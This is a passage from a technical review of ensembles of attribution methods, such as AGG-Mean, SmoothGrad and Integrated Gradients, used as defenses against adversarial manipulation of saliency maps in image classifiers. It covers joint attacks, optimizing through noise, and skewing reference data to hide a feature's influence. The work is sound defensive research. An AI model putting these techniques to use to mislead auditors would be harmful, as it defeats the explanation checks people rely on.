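This is compatible with Rieger and Hansen's result, even though Guided Backpropagation and LRP both use a backward pass. An image altered to fool one of these methods may leave the other's map mostly intact, even if the same technique would fool the other when aimed at it. Low transfer therefore protects against an attacker who knows of only one method in the combination, but much less against an attacker who knows them all and can reuse one technique to target them together.

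Rieger and Hansen combined LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, all of which use a backward pass. They left out Grad-CAM because they concentrated on methods that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. That makes sense for testing a defense on hard cases, but their results don't show the effect of adding a method from another family. Hahnemann and colleagues have since called Grad-CAM particularly vulnerable. It may still be useful in a combination if attacks on the other methods don't change its explanations, though the defender shouldn't count on it to resist attacks by itself.

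### Weak members

A method can differ from the others in an ensemble and still make the ensemble worse. Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*. They trained a neural network to predict frost in Polish municipalities from eight atmospheric measurements. Frost occurred in about 1% of cases. They explained the frost cases with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and an ensemble of all three.

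To test robustness, they created 100 slightly altered versions of each case, moving the measurements toward those of similar real cases so that the versions stayed realistic. They discarded any version that changed the prediction. The score is the average rank correlation between the original case's explanation and those of the remaining versions.

| Method | Robustness (%) | Standard deviation |
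|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 97.69 | 2.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.34 | 8.35 |
| LRP | 76.77 | 15.70 |
| Ensemble | 79.03 | 12.56 |

The ensemble is barely better than its worst member and nearly 19 points below its best. Vascotto and colleagues attribute this to LRP, which sometimes returned a score of zero for every feature even after they chose a variant that reduced the problem.

LRP alone can't explain the whole drop, because the three members average 87.9, almost nine points more than the ensemble. Bhatt and colleagues' bound on the sensitivity of a combination doesn't rule out an ensemble scoring below its members' average. The bound applies to distances between maps, not rank correlations, and it doesn't cover rank-based combination rules, such as the one the frost ensemble uses from Vascotto and colleagues' earlier work. A map of zeros has no meaningful ranks, so it may do more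 damage under such a rule than in a plain average.

The frost study is good evidence that one unreliable member can cancel the benefit of combining methods. It doesn't show how much such a member would help an attacker, because it tested only small natural changes. It also used only eight features, so a single swap in the ranking has a large effect on the rank correlation, and all three members work backward through the network.

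Rieger and Hansen also found that averaging a few good methods worked better than averaging a larger set that included weaker ones. They compared maps with regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 images. On a ResNet101, averaging only the two best methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, gave a cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for AGG-Mean over the larger set. On VGG19 the difference was only 0.01. However, agreement with people is not evidence that a map reflects what the network does.

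### The same method can be strong on one network and weak on another

Which method in a combination is weak depends on the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, one convolutional and seven that use or incorporate transformers, which relate parts of an image to one another through attention. It measured how much each method's map changed under small random changes to the image, so lower scores mean more stable maps. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was the most stable method on the convolutional ResNet-50, scoring 0.19, but it scored 17.2 on the transformer ViT-B/16.

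A few images account for much of that figure. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. This is still bad for a defender, because an attacker can look for the images on which a member behaves worst. On another transformer, MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. The software needs a rule for such cases, because one undefined map makes the whole average undefined.

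Nishankar and colleagues found that a standard software implementation of LRP did not run on any of their seven networks, and that a version written for transformers had suitable rules for only one. A defender with a current network may therefore not be able to rebuild Rieger and Hansen's combination from standard software.

A map can also be stable because it shows very little. Attention rollout, which follows the attention weights through the layers, had the best score on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. Adding such a method to the combination would dilute the other methods' information as much as any attack on them. A method that ignores the model's weights would look equally stable.

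None of these tests involved an attacker. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a transformer that matches images with text. They targeted the map that shows how well each patch of the image matches a text label, without changing the prediction. Maps from ScoreCAM (an activation method), RISE and a gradient-based method also shifted, although the attack had not targeted them.

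If this result holds generally, it weakens the case for combining methods, since these three come from different families. One possible explanation is that the attack changes the network's internal representation of the patches, which all the methods depend on in some way. But the evidence is thin, because Babadi and Karimipour show the shifts in example images without measuring them. They also say that the three methods produce diffuse, poor maps on CLIP even for clean images, and a poor map may shift under almost any change. To establish transfer, they would have to compare the shifts with those caused by random noise of the same size.

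### The cost of each member

Rieger and Hansen excluded Integrated Gradients from their combination because it took about thirty times as much computation as the other methods, which would have slowed their experiments considerably. They left out SmoothGrad for a similar reason. The exact ratio depends on how many points the software samples between the baseline and the input. Nishankar and colleagues measured these average times per map:

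| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 21 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 27 ms |
| Plain gradient | 32 ms |
| Integrated Gradients | 480 ms |
| RISE | 670 ms |
| LIME | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion (covers one part of the image after another) | 11 s |

Differences in running time among the fastest methods probably mean little, since SmoothGrad averages many gradients and should not be faster than a single one. The gap between these methods and the perturbation methods is real, so combining both kinds for variety takes more time. Running the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and RISE together takes about 0.73 seconds, and RISE takes up 92% of that. This is acceptable for a doctor looking at one scan, but too slow for a service that explains every image it processes.

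Adding a slow method increases the attacker's computation far more than the defender's. Rieger and Hansen's attack on AGG-Mean took 1,500 steps, and the attacker has to recompute the members' maps at each one. At 480 ms per map, including Integrated Gradients would add at least 12 minutes per image for the attacker, while the defender computes the map once. This would slow down an attacker who needs thousands of altered images, but would hardly affect one who needs a single image.

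### A selection procedure

The following procedure is this text's own, put together from the evidence above.

1. **List the candidates that run on the actual network and take one from each family.** Results from another architecture are a poor guide. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they located objects, the rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35.

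2. **Remove candidates that fail alone.** Run each on a few hundred clean images and on copies with slight random noise. Drop methods that often return empty or undefined maps, change drastically under noise, or produce nearly the same flat map for every image. Surviving a direct attack can't be a condition, because every single method that Rieger and Hansen attacked gave way.

3. **Measure a transfer matrix.** Attack each remaining candidate in turn and compute all the maps for each altered image. Divide each map's shift by its shift when the attack targets it directly. Add a row for random noise of the same size, to separate transfer from general instability. For explanation-preserving attacks, make a second matrix with an ordinary attack as the comparison, as Zhang and colleagues did, and look for large distances instead of small ones.

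4. **Compare possible combinations by their worst row.** If direct attacks move all the scaled maps by the same distance, the average of a row over the chosen members is the most that the mean can move, as a share of that distance.

5. **Weigh the improvement against the computing time.**

Here is an example of steps 3 to 5 with invented numbers for a prediction-preserving attack:

| Attack aimed at | Gradient map | LRP map | Grad-CAM map | RISE map |
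|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| LRP | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| RISE | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The worst row averages 0.60 for the gradient, LRP and Grad-CAM together. Replacing LRP with RISE lowers this to 0.50. Using all four gives 0.48, so LRP adds almost nothing when the gradient is already included. Whether the reduction from 0.60 to 0.50 justifies an extra two-thirds of a second per image depends on the application.

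The matrix covers only attacks on one method at a time. An attacker who targets the whole combination can exceed these values, so the chosen set still needs testing against a joint attack.

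## Averaging over baselines and perturbed inputs

A defender can also build an ensemble from a single attribution method by running it many times and changing the input, the model's weights or the baseline each time. The members then share units and sign conventions, which avoids most of the scaling problems of mixed ensembles, but they also share the method's weaknesses.

### Noisy copies of the input

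SmoothGrad, the best-known ensemble of this kind, comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*. Its map is

M̂(x) = [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)] / n,

where M is the gradient map and each ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues wanted cleaner pictures, not a defense. They suspected that the speckle in gradient maps comes from slopes that fluctuate over tiny distances, and they found such fluctuations between a photograph and a copy with invisible noise.

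Averaging helps because the noisy copies fall on different linear pieces of the network. Take the earlier example max(x₁, x₂), where a shift of 0.01 in each feature moved all the credit from one feature to the other. A noisy copy contributes the map (1, 0) if its first feature comes out larger and (0, 1) otherwise. With very many copies, each feature's score is therefore its chance of being the larger one:

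| σ | Map at (1.01, 1.00) | Map at (1.00, 1.01) | Map at (1.50, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.64, 0.36) |

At σ = 0.1, the same attack moves only about 6% of the credit. At σ = 1, it moves almost none, but the second feature gets over a third of the credit at (1.50, 1.00), where it is clearly smaller than the first and small changes to it don't affect the output.

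Using more copies reduces the random variation in the score, but only a larger σ makes the underlying average change more slowly. In this example, the score from n copies has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which is 0.16 for 10 copies and 0.07 for 50. At σ = 0.1, this error is larger than the gap between the two features, so two runs on the same input could easily rank them differently. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) measured the distance between the SmoothGrad maps of inputs and their random neighbors, and found that this distance leveled off at around 200 copies.

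Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, which they chose by eye and which varies with the image. High noise produces impossible inputs. A pure white pixel is at the top of its range, so about half of its noisy values lie outside that range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and puts their share at up to 12.6%. Heavy smoothing can also make the map less faithful. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), more smoothing kept lowering sensitivity on images of handwritten digits, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. A defender who raises σ until the map stops changing will probably add too much noise.

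### Noisy weights and median tests

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to the network's weights instead of the input. In the max example, this moves the boundary between the linear pieces past the input, instead of moving the input across the boundary, so the smoothing effect is similar. Too much noise would ruin the network, so the paper's rule of thumb is to stop increasing it when accuracy has dropped by about 5%. A combined version, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the weights and the input. Each run explains a slightly different network, which may be awkward for an auditor who has to explain one particular network's decision.

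Gan and colleagues' MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), from *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), also computes maps for noisy copies but runs a hypothesis test on each feature's scores. Suppose a feature counts as important if its median score is above 0.5, and its score exceeds 0.5 in nine of ten noisy copies. If the true median were 0.5 or less, each score would have at most an even chance of exceeding 0.5, and nine or more would exceed it at most 1.1% of the time, so the evidence that the feature matters is significant. The same calculation gives a confidence interval, since the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest of ten scores contains the median about 98% of the time.

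A MeTFA map shows which scores are uncertain, and Gan and colleagues report that it is more stable than a SmoothGrad map. But each score's interval is based only on noisy copies of the input that the software receives. If an attacker has found an image for which nearly all the noisy copies produce the same false map, the interval will be narrow and the score will still be wrong. A statistically significant score is therefore not evidence that nobody has tampered with the input.

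### Several baselines

Integrated Gradients offers another thing to vary. For a baseline x̄, feature i gets the score

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt,

where t runs along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Consider a two-pixel image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model that looks for a dark pixel next to a bright one, f = x₂ − x₁. The image is (0, 1), so the output is 1. The gradient is (−1, 1) everywhere, and the integral changes nothing:

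| Baseline | Score of dark pixel | Score of bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | −1 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | −1 × (0 − 1) = 1 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The black baseline assigns all the credit to the bright pixel, the white baseline assigns it all to the dark one, and the average splits it between them. The average is arguably the best description of this model, which depends on both pixels. Averaging also avoids a problem that Smilkov and colleagues point out in methods that multiply by the pixel value, which never highlight a black ball on a white background even when the classifier correctly finds it.

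For this linear model, the average equals the map for a mid-gray baseline, but this isn't true in general. For the product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the maps for baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), while the map for the baseline halfway between them is (0.375, 0.375). The averaged scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines, and a defender should report them as explaining that difference.

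Some baselines are poor choices for averaging. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested twelve baselines with their own variant of Integrated Gradients on two networks. Black, white and other fixed colors gave similar results. Replacing black with Gaussian noise cut the overlap between the map and the object from 0.13 to 0.03 on EVA-02, a transformer, but made almost no difference on ResNet101. Choosing a random color for each image made the maps about a hundred times less stable on ResNet101 but had no such effect on EVA-02. A fixed, published set of plain colors therefore seems a safer starting point than random baselines.

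Using a fixed set of baselines also stops whoever runs the software from choosing the baseline. If a bank could choose a single baseline, it could pick an imaginary applicant from the same postcode as the real one, and the postcode's score would be exactly zero.

### Reference data and who can tamper with it

Expected gradients extends baseline averaging by drawing the baselines from a dataset, often the training data. In practice, the software picks a random record and a random point on the line from that record to the input, then computes one term of the Integrated Gradients formula at that point. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Each score then measures a feature's contribution relative to typical data, which is a more sensible baseline for a loan application than an applicant whose entries are all zero.

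Whoever chooses the reference data can change the result. Suppose a bank's linear model subtracts 0.8 from the score of anyone who lives in a certain district, and a quarter of all applicants live there. For a linear model, the expected-gradients attribution for a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value in the reference data. If the reference data matches the applicants, someone from the district gets an attribution of −0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.6. If the bank fills 90% of the reference data with people from the district, the attribution shrinks to −0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.08. The model, the application and the decision are unchanged, and drawing more records from the same data won't correct the attribution. The biased sampling that Baniecki and Biecek describe for SHAP works the same way.

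The company that owns the data can do this most easily, but so can an employee or contractor with write access to the reference file. If the software takes its references from recent submissions, an outsider could skew them by submitting many chosen applications. Combining methods offers little protection if they all use the same file. An auditor can draw the reference sample independently, keep a fixed copy, and compare its averages with those of the applicant population. In the example, a district share of 90% instead of 25% would stand out. An attacker who changes combinations of features without changing any feature's average would be harder to catch.

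### How smoothed maps hold up under attack

Dombrowski and colleagues tested smoothing as a defense in two situations. In the easier one, the attacker optimized an image against the unsmoothed map before the defender applied SmoothGrad. Increasing the noise recovered the original map. Their own alternative, β-smoothing, also recovered it. This method replaces each ReLU with softplus at a low β, around 1, when computing the map, but keeps the ReLUs for the prediction.

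They also proved that, for a network with one layer, averaging the ReLU gradient over noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient, with more noise corresponding to a lower β. This links SmoothGrad to their bound on how fast a map can change, which is proportional to β. For deeper networks, they observed that SmoothGrad and softplus maps look alike but did not prove that they are equivalent.

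Defense is harder when the attacker knows about the smoothing and attacks the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such targeted attacks on each version of the plain gradient and LRP, using ten noisy copies for SmoothGrad. In most runs, the smoothed map was less similar to the target than the unsmoothed one, even though the attacks changed the image by as much or more. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing did about equally well. Dombrowski and colleagues call the improvement substantial but present it in scatter plots without averages, so its size is hard to compare with that of other defenses.

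Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found in *On Smoothed Explanations* that smoothed maps resist mainly additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel value. Combining these with non-additive attacks, which change the image in other ways, such as by shifting or bending it slightly, can still manipulate the maps. A plausible reason is that SmoothGrad averages over images that differ by independent noise in each pixel. A shift of one pixel is hard to see but greatly changes the values along every sharp edge, in a pattern that such noise almost never produces.

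Stability under random changes is easier to measure, and Myana and colleagues did so on six networks. They applied 50 random perturbations to each of 100 images and recorded the largest change in the map. They also attacked Integrated Gradients, but not SmoothGrad, with perturbations limited to the same size:

| Network | SmoothGrad, random | Integrated Gradients, random | Integrated Gradients, attacked |
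|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| EfficientNet | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.27 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.76 |
| ViT-Base | 0.05 | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| EVA-02 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| DeiT3 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.39 |

SmoothGrad's maps changed 5 to 17 times less than those of Integrated Gradients, though some of this difference may arise because SmoothGrad's scores are smaller. When the change in the map is divided by the map's size, SmoothGrad was better on four networks and worse on two, including ResNet101, where it was more than three times worse. The last column shows that an attacker can change a map about two to four times as much as random noise does, so SmoothGrad's results under random noise are little guide to its worst case.

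Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but it protects poorly against manipulation. When Rieger and Hansen attacked it, its correlation with the target map rose by 0.82, the largest gain among their four single methods. However, the attacks had to change the image nearly four times as much, in mean squared difference, as those on the plain gradient. The protection is probably weak partly because Integrated Gradients averages along a single line toward the baseline, while SmoothGrad's noise covers every direction around the input.

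Even so, noise gives only a weak guarantee in high dimensions. If no gradient map is longer than B, then by a standard calculation an attack of length L moves the average over infinitely many noisy copies by at most 0.8 × B × L/σ. Two such maps can't differ by more than 2B anyway, so the bound is useless for attacks longer than 2.5σ. At 10% noise, an attacker can exceed that length by changing every value in a 224 × 224 color image by a sixth of a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. SmoothGrad's resistance to larger attacks therefore depends on how real networks behave. Some other methods based on random sampling do have certified guarantees, such as the one Wang and Jia (2026) prove in *EnsembleSHAP*.

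### Optimizing through the noise

An attacker who knows about SmoothGrad can look for a change δ to the image with the same objective as Dombrowski and colleagues, but with the average in place of the single map. The first term becomes

‖[M(x + δ + ε₁) + … + M(x + δ + εₙ)] / n − target map‖²,

and the term that holds the output steady stays as it was.

The attacker can still use gradient descent, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Averaging over n copies makes each step take n times as much computation. With 1,500 steps and ten copies, the attacker computes 15,000 maps, which is slow but feasible for one image.

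Fresh random noise for every map doesn't stop this, because the attacker doesn't need to know which noise the defender will draw. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) notes that attackers usually have no access to the noise generator, and it assumes a known random seed for its own experiment. But an attacker without the seed can draw new noise with the same σ at every step, which leads to a δ that works for typical noise rather than for one particular draw. The attacker's average and the defender's both estimate the same underlying map, so a δ that moves that map moves both.

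If the defender used so few copies that the result was unpredictable, two maps of the same honest input would differ, as with a randomly drawn method. A smoothed map resists manipulation because the underlying average changes slowly, and hiding the random numbers adds little protection.

Fresh noise does have one use, which is to keep the attacker from knowing the noise patterns. If the defender always uses the same ten, an attacker who learns them can look for a δ that exploits just those ten noisy copies. A defender can prevent this by generating the noise from a secret seed for each input, and can store the seed so that an auditor can reproduce the map later.

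### One method many times or several methods once

Averaging more runs of one method reduces only the random part of its error. Suppose a model's output rises with income up to a limit, f = min(x, 1), and an applicant's income is x = 3, far above the limit. The gradient there is zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, a noisy copy falls below the limit about three times in 100,000, so SmoothGrad gives income a score of practically zero whether it uses ten copies or ten thousand. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives income a score of 1, because it accumulates the gradients between 0 and 3, including those where the output is still rising. The average of the two scores is 0.5, which at least shows that income played a part.

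Combining different methods can correct errors that averaging repeated runs of one method can't, provided the methods don't share those errors. For example, adding DeepLIFT to Integrated Gradients with the same black baseline would still leave black pixels with zero attribution, because both methods compare the input with that baseline.

Rieger and Hansen conjecture that averaging diverse methods smooths the map much as SmoothGrad does, with less computation. The claim about computation is reasonable, since the three methods in their ensemble need roughly three backward passes and SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. The difference in running time may be smaller, because a graphics processor can handle many noisy copies at once. β-smoothing needs only one pass, but Rieger and Hansen object that it explains a different network from the one that makes the prediction.

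The claim that the smoothing is the same is harder to accept. SmoothGrad evaluates the network at many points, which turns a sudden jump in the gradient into a gradual change, whereas AGG-Mean evaluates several methods at one point. If the input crosses a boundary between two linear pieces and one of three maps jumps by a distance d, the average still jumps just as suddenly, by d/3. Methods that all use a backward pass may also jump at the same boundaries, since they depend on which ReLUs are active at that input.

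A simpler explanation for AGG-Mean's resistance is that the attacker has trouble moving all the maps in the same direction, as the formula for the mean's shift describes. The two explanations may be connected, since Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that a network's smoothness may be related to how well attacks transfer between methods.

Rieger and Hansen report no attack on SmoothGrad, so their experiments can't show whether combining methods protects explanations better than averaging over noisy inputs. A fair comparison would give each defense the same number of backward passes, say 30, and let the attacker optimize against each one directly. It would test SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies against an ensemble of three methods, each averaged over ten noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues showed that noise can smooth Integrated Gradients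 and Guided Backpropagation in addition to the plain gradient, so a defender can use both kinds of averaging together. If the mixed ensemble did no better than SmoothGrad, the diversity of methods would be adding little protection for the computation it takes.

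## Testing the combination against an attacker who knows it

Only one published experiment seems to have run a joint attack on an average of different attribution methods. It worked, but less well than attacks on single methods. How much protection averaging gives depends on whether a better attack would have done more damage.

### The attack on AGG-Mean

In that experiment, Rieger and Hansen averaged LRP, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient on the VGG16 network, a combination called AGG-Mean. The attacker knew the network's weights, the methods being averaged and their proportions. For each of 100 ImageNet images, the attacker looked for a faint change that would give the image the AGG-Mean map of another image without changing the network's output. The attacker used the same search as Dombrowski and colleagues, but applied it to the average instead of a single map.

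Rieger and Hansen also attacked each member and Integrated Gradients directly:

| Method attacked | Gain in correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Change in squared error (scaled) | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | −3.25 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | −1.45 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | −1.76 | 0.0102 |
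| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.89 | 0.0013 |

The correlation measures how closely two maps rise and fall together from pixel to pixel, whatever their scale. The overlap is the share of the brightest tenth of pixels that two maps have in common, which would be about 10% for two random maps. The squared error is the average squared difference between their scores. As in the transfer test, each figure is the change since before the attack, so zero means the attacker gained nothing. The squared error figures are negative because the error falls as maps become more alike. The last column gives the mean squared difference between the altered and original images.

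AGG-Mean reduces the gain in correlation by 27% and the gain in overlap by 40% compared with the plain gradient, the hardest single method to attack. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the choice of images doesn't explain these differences.

On squared error, AGG-Mean barely differs from the plain gradient. But squared error is hard to compare across methods, because it depends on how peaked their maps are, and averaging flattens peaks. As a rough calculation, suppose the attacks on the three members had succeeded completely, so that 0.92, 3.25 and 1.45 were the full squared distances between the original and target maps. The squared distance for the average would then be 0.62 (their sum divided by nine) if the three differences were perpendicular to one another, and 1.75 if they all pointed the same way. A drop of 0.89 could therefore mean that the attacker reached the target or got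 only about halfway.

The gain in correlation has a similar problem, since it can't exceed one minus the correlation before the attack. For Integrated Gradients, a gain of 0.82 implies a starting correlation of at most 0.18. Rieger and Hansen don't give the starting correlation for AGG-Mean. It may well be higher, because averaging removes noise that differs between methods and keeps what the maps of most photographs share, such as a bright center. If it were 0.4, a gain of 0.54 would be close to the maximum of 0.6. The table alone doesn't rule out such an extreme case, but the paper's example images make it unlikely, because the attacked AGG-Mean maps still look much like the originals.

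### Blanking the center of the map

Rieger and Hansen ran another joint attack that needs no target map and so avoids these problems. The attacker tries to remove all the scores from a square in the middle of the map, where the object usually is. The table shows how much of the map's total lies inside the square:

| Method attacked | Before | After | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 34% | 2.1% | 6% |
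| Guided Backpropagation | 41% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 38% | 1.5% | 4% |
| LRP | 37% | 0.4% | 1% |
| AGG-Mean | 37% | 5.1% | 14% |

AGG-Mean preserves more than twice as much of the total score in the square as any single method does, but the attacker still removes 86% of it. If the square covers a quarter of the image, its pixels in the attribution map were on average 1.8 times as bright as the rest before the attack and about a sixth as bright as the rest afterwards. Someone looking at the map after the attack would probably conclude that the middle of the picture had little effect on the network's output.

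The longer preprint by Rieger and Hansen gives different numbers for this test. AGG-Mean preserves 31%, Integrated Gradients 21%, the plain gradient 20%, and the other two 2% each. Both versions describe the square as a quarter of the image in size, but in the preprint it holds only about 10% of the scores before the attack. The preprint may therefore have used a square with sides a quarter as long as the image's, which would cover a sixteenth of the area. AGG-Mean does best in both versions, but in the preprint it preserves only 1.5 times as much as the best single method, compared with 2.3 times in the shorter version.

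### Whether the attacker pushed hard enough

The attacks on AGG-Mean changed the images less than any of the others. The typical change per pixel, found by taking square roots, was about 70% of that for the attacks on the plain gradient and a third of that for the attacks on Guided Backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen read this as support for their defense. It could also mean that the search stopped too early, since an attacker who achieves less while changing the image less may be able to achieve more by changing it further.

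One possible cause is that the three members' gradients partly cancel, so each step moves the image only a little. Larger steps or a longer search might overcome this obstacle. For AGG-Mean, Rieger and Hansen report only one learning rate (0.001) and one search length (1,500 steps), and they don't show whether the map was still approaching its target when the search ended. The evidence for SmoothGrad is stronger on this point, because the attacks on smoothed maps achieved less while changing the images as much or more.

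The switch from softplus to ReLU may also account for part of the result. The search runs on a softplus copy of the network, which may approximate the real one better for some methods than for others. An image that works on the copy could miss the target on the real network, and this would look like robustness. Reporting the similarity on both networks would show how much the switch weakened the attack.

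The experiment also covers only one convolutional network. The three combined methods all use a backward pass, and Grad-CAM is not among them. The averages hide differences between images. AGG-Mean moved toward the target less than Guided Backpropagation did on most of the 100 images, but not all, and an attacker who can choose which image to submit will look for the exceptions.

Later readers have sometimes missed that this experiment included a joint attack. Baniecki and Biecek write in their survey that the ensemble stays close to the original map because the attack targets only a single method. That explanation describes poor transfer but omits the harder test, in which the attacker targets the average itself. Someone who relied on the survey could think that nobody had tried a joint attack, or that one would defeat the defense completely.

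### What happened to ensembles of classifiers

Researchers have more experience with ensembles that protect a network's predictions from an attacker who wants a wrong label. Rieger and Hansen cite one of these, by Pang and colleagues, as a motivation for combining explanations. Pang and colleagues trained several networks to differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes, so that an image that fools one network is less likely to fool the others. They reported that the strongest version still classified 48% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs.

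Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same trained ensemble with the same limit on the size of the change. They suspected that the original attacks, most of which took only ten steps, had not converged. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each improvement to the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
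| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The defense was the same in every row, and none of the attacks required a new technique. Increasing the step size alone removed almost half of the defense's apparent protection. Rieger and Hansen's attack took far more than ten steps, but the number of steps doesn't by itself show that an attack converged, especially when the learning rate is small.

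Tramèr and colleagues also broke an ensemble of three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision and decide by majority vote. They attacked the average of the networks' class probabilities, which reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%. The attack succeeded even though this average only approximates the vote that the defense uses. An attack on the mean may therefore also work against a defense that combines attribution maps by the median or by ranks.

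He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked more generally whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one. In one experiment, they combined three detectors of tampered images and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. To fool the combination, the attacker needed an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network without detectors, but He and colleagues still describe the changes as imperceptible.

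Images made to evade one detector evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, but images made to evade either of those two nearly always evaded the first. He and colleagues suggest that this transfer made the joint attack easier. Even so, an attacker who optimized against all three detectors together succeeded despite the two low rates. Low transfer between detectors is therefore weak evidence that their combination will resist a joint attack.

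Another result from He and colleagues shows that comparing attacks can be misleading. They tested a detector that compares the network's output on an image with its outputs on a smoothed copy and on a copy with fewer color levels. On CIFAR-10, fooling this detector took an average distortion of 0.60, but fooling the network on the copy with fewer colors had taken 0.95. An image that passes the detector will almost always be misclassified in the copy with fewer colors too, so fooling the detector should have taken at least as much distortion. The attack on the single component had probably missed better solutions. The attack on AGG-Mean may have missed them too, making averaging look stronger than it is.

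The comparison with classifiers has limits. An attacker can change a label by pushing one class score above another, whereas a targeted map attack has to control the scores of thousands of pixels. This is equally true of a single map, because averaging doesn't add scores. A map of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 scores, whether it comes from one method or from the mean of three, and the attacker can adjust 150,528 color values. Only an attacker who wanted to dictate all three members' maps separately would have as many scores to control as values to adjust. The members of AGG-Mean also explain the same network, while Pang and colleagues trained several, so AGG-Mean probably has less diversity to draw on.

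A better-tuned attack would probably increase the correlation by more than 0.54. It is hard to predict whether it would match the 0.74 increase for the plain gradient, because some of the conflict between the members may be real rather than a result of poor tuning.

### Later work

Between 2024 and 2026, no one appears to have replicated the AGG-Mean test or tried a stronger joint attack on a combined map. When Zhang and colleagues proposed the defense, they warned that an attacker could optimize against all the attribution methods at once and said it was crucial to design for this. Their own attacks preserved the explanation, while Rieger and Hansen tested only attacks that preserved the prediction. Nobody seems to have tested whether an attacker can change the predicted label while keeping a combined map looking normal.

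Newer ensembles haven't been tested against an attacker who knows the combination. Vascotto and colleagues leave their ensemble's resistance to attacks for future work, although they write that aggregated explanations have proved more resilient in many contexts. Decker and colleagues compared three gradient-based methods, three perturbation-based methods and a combination of all six on 100 images, using their optimized weights. Under random noise, the perturbation-based methods were much more stable than the gradient-based ones, and combining all six improved stability further. The experiment didn't include an attack, but its results are a reason to test such mixed combinations under a joint attack.

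*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) uses "joint" to mean fooling the classifier and its attribution map together, not fooling several attribution methods. The attack is still relevant because it looks for a single perturbation that works on many images. If someone extended it to a combined map, the attacker would have to do the heavy computation for slow attribution methods only once instead of for every image.

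Keeping the model's weights secret may not be enough protection either. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, present an attack that changes the maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a version of DeepLIFT in a single step, using only the model's predictions and explanations. They didn't test it on a combined map, but an attacker who can request combined maps could try the same approach without knowing which methods went into them.

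### A test for a new combination

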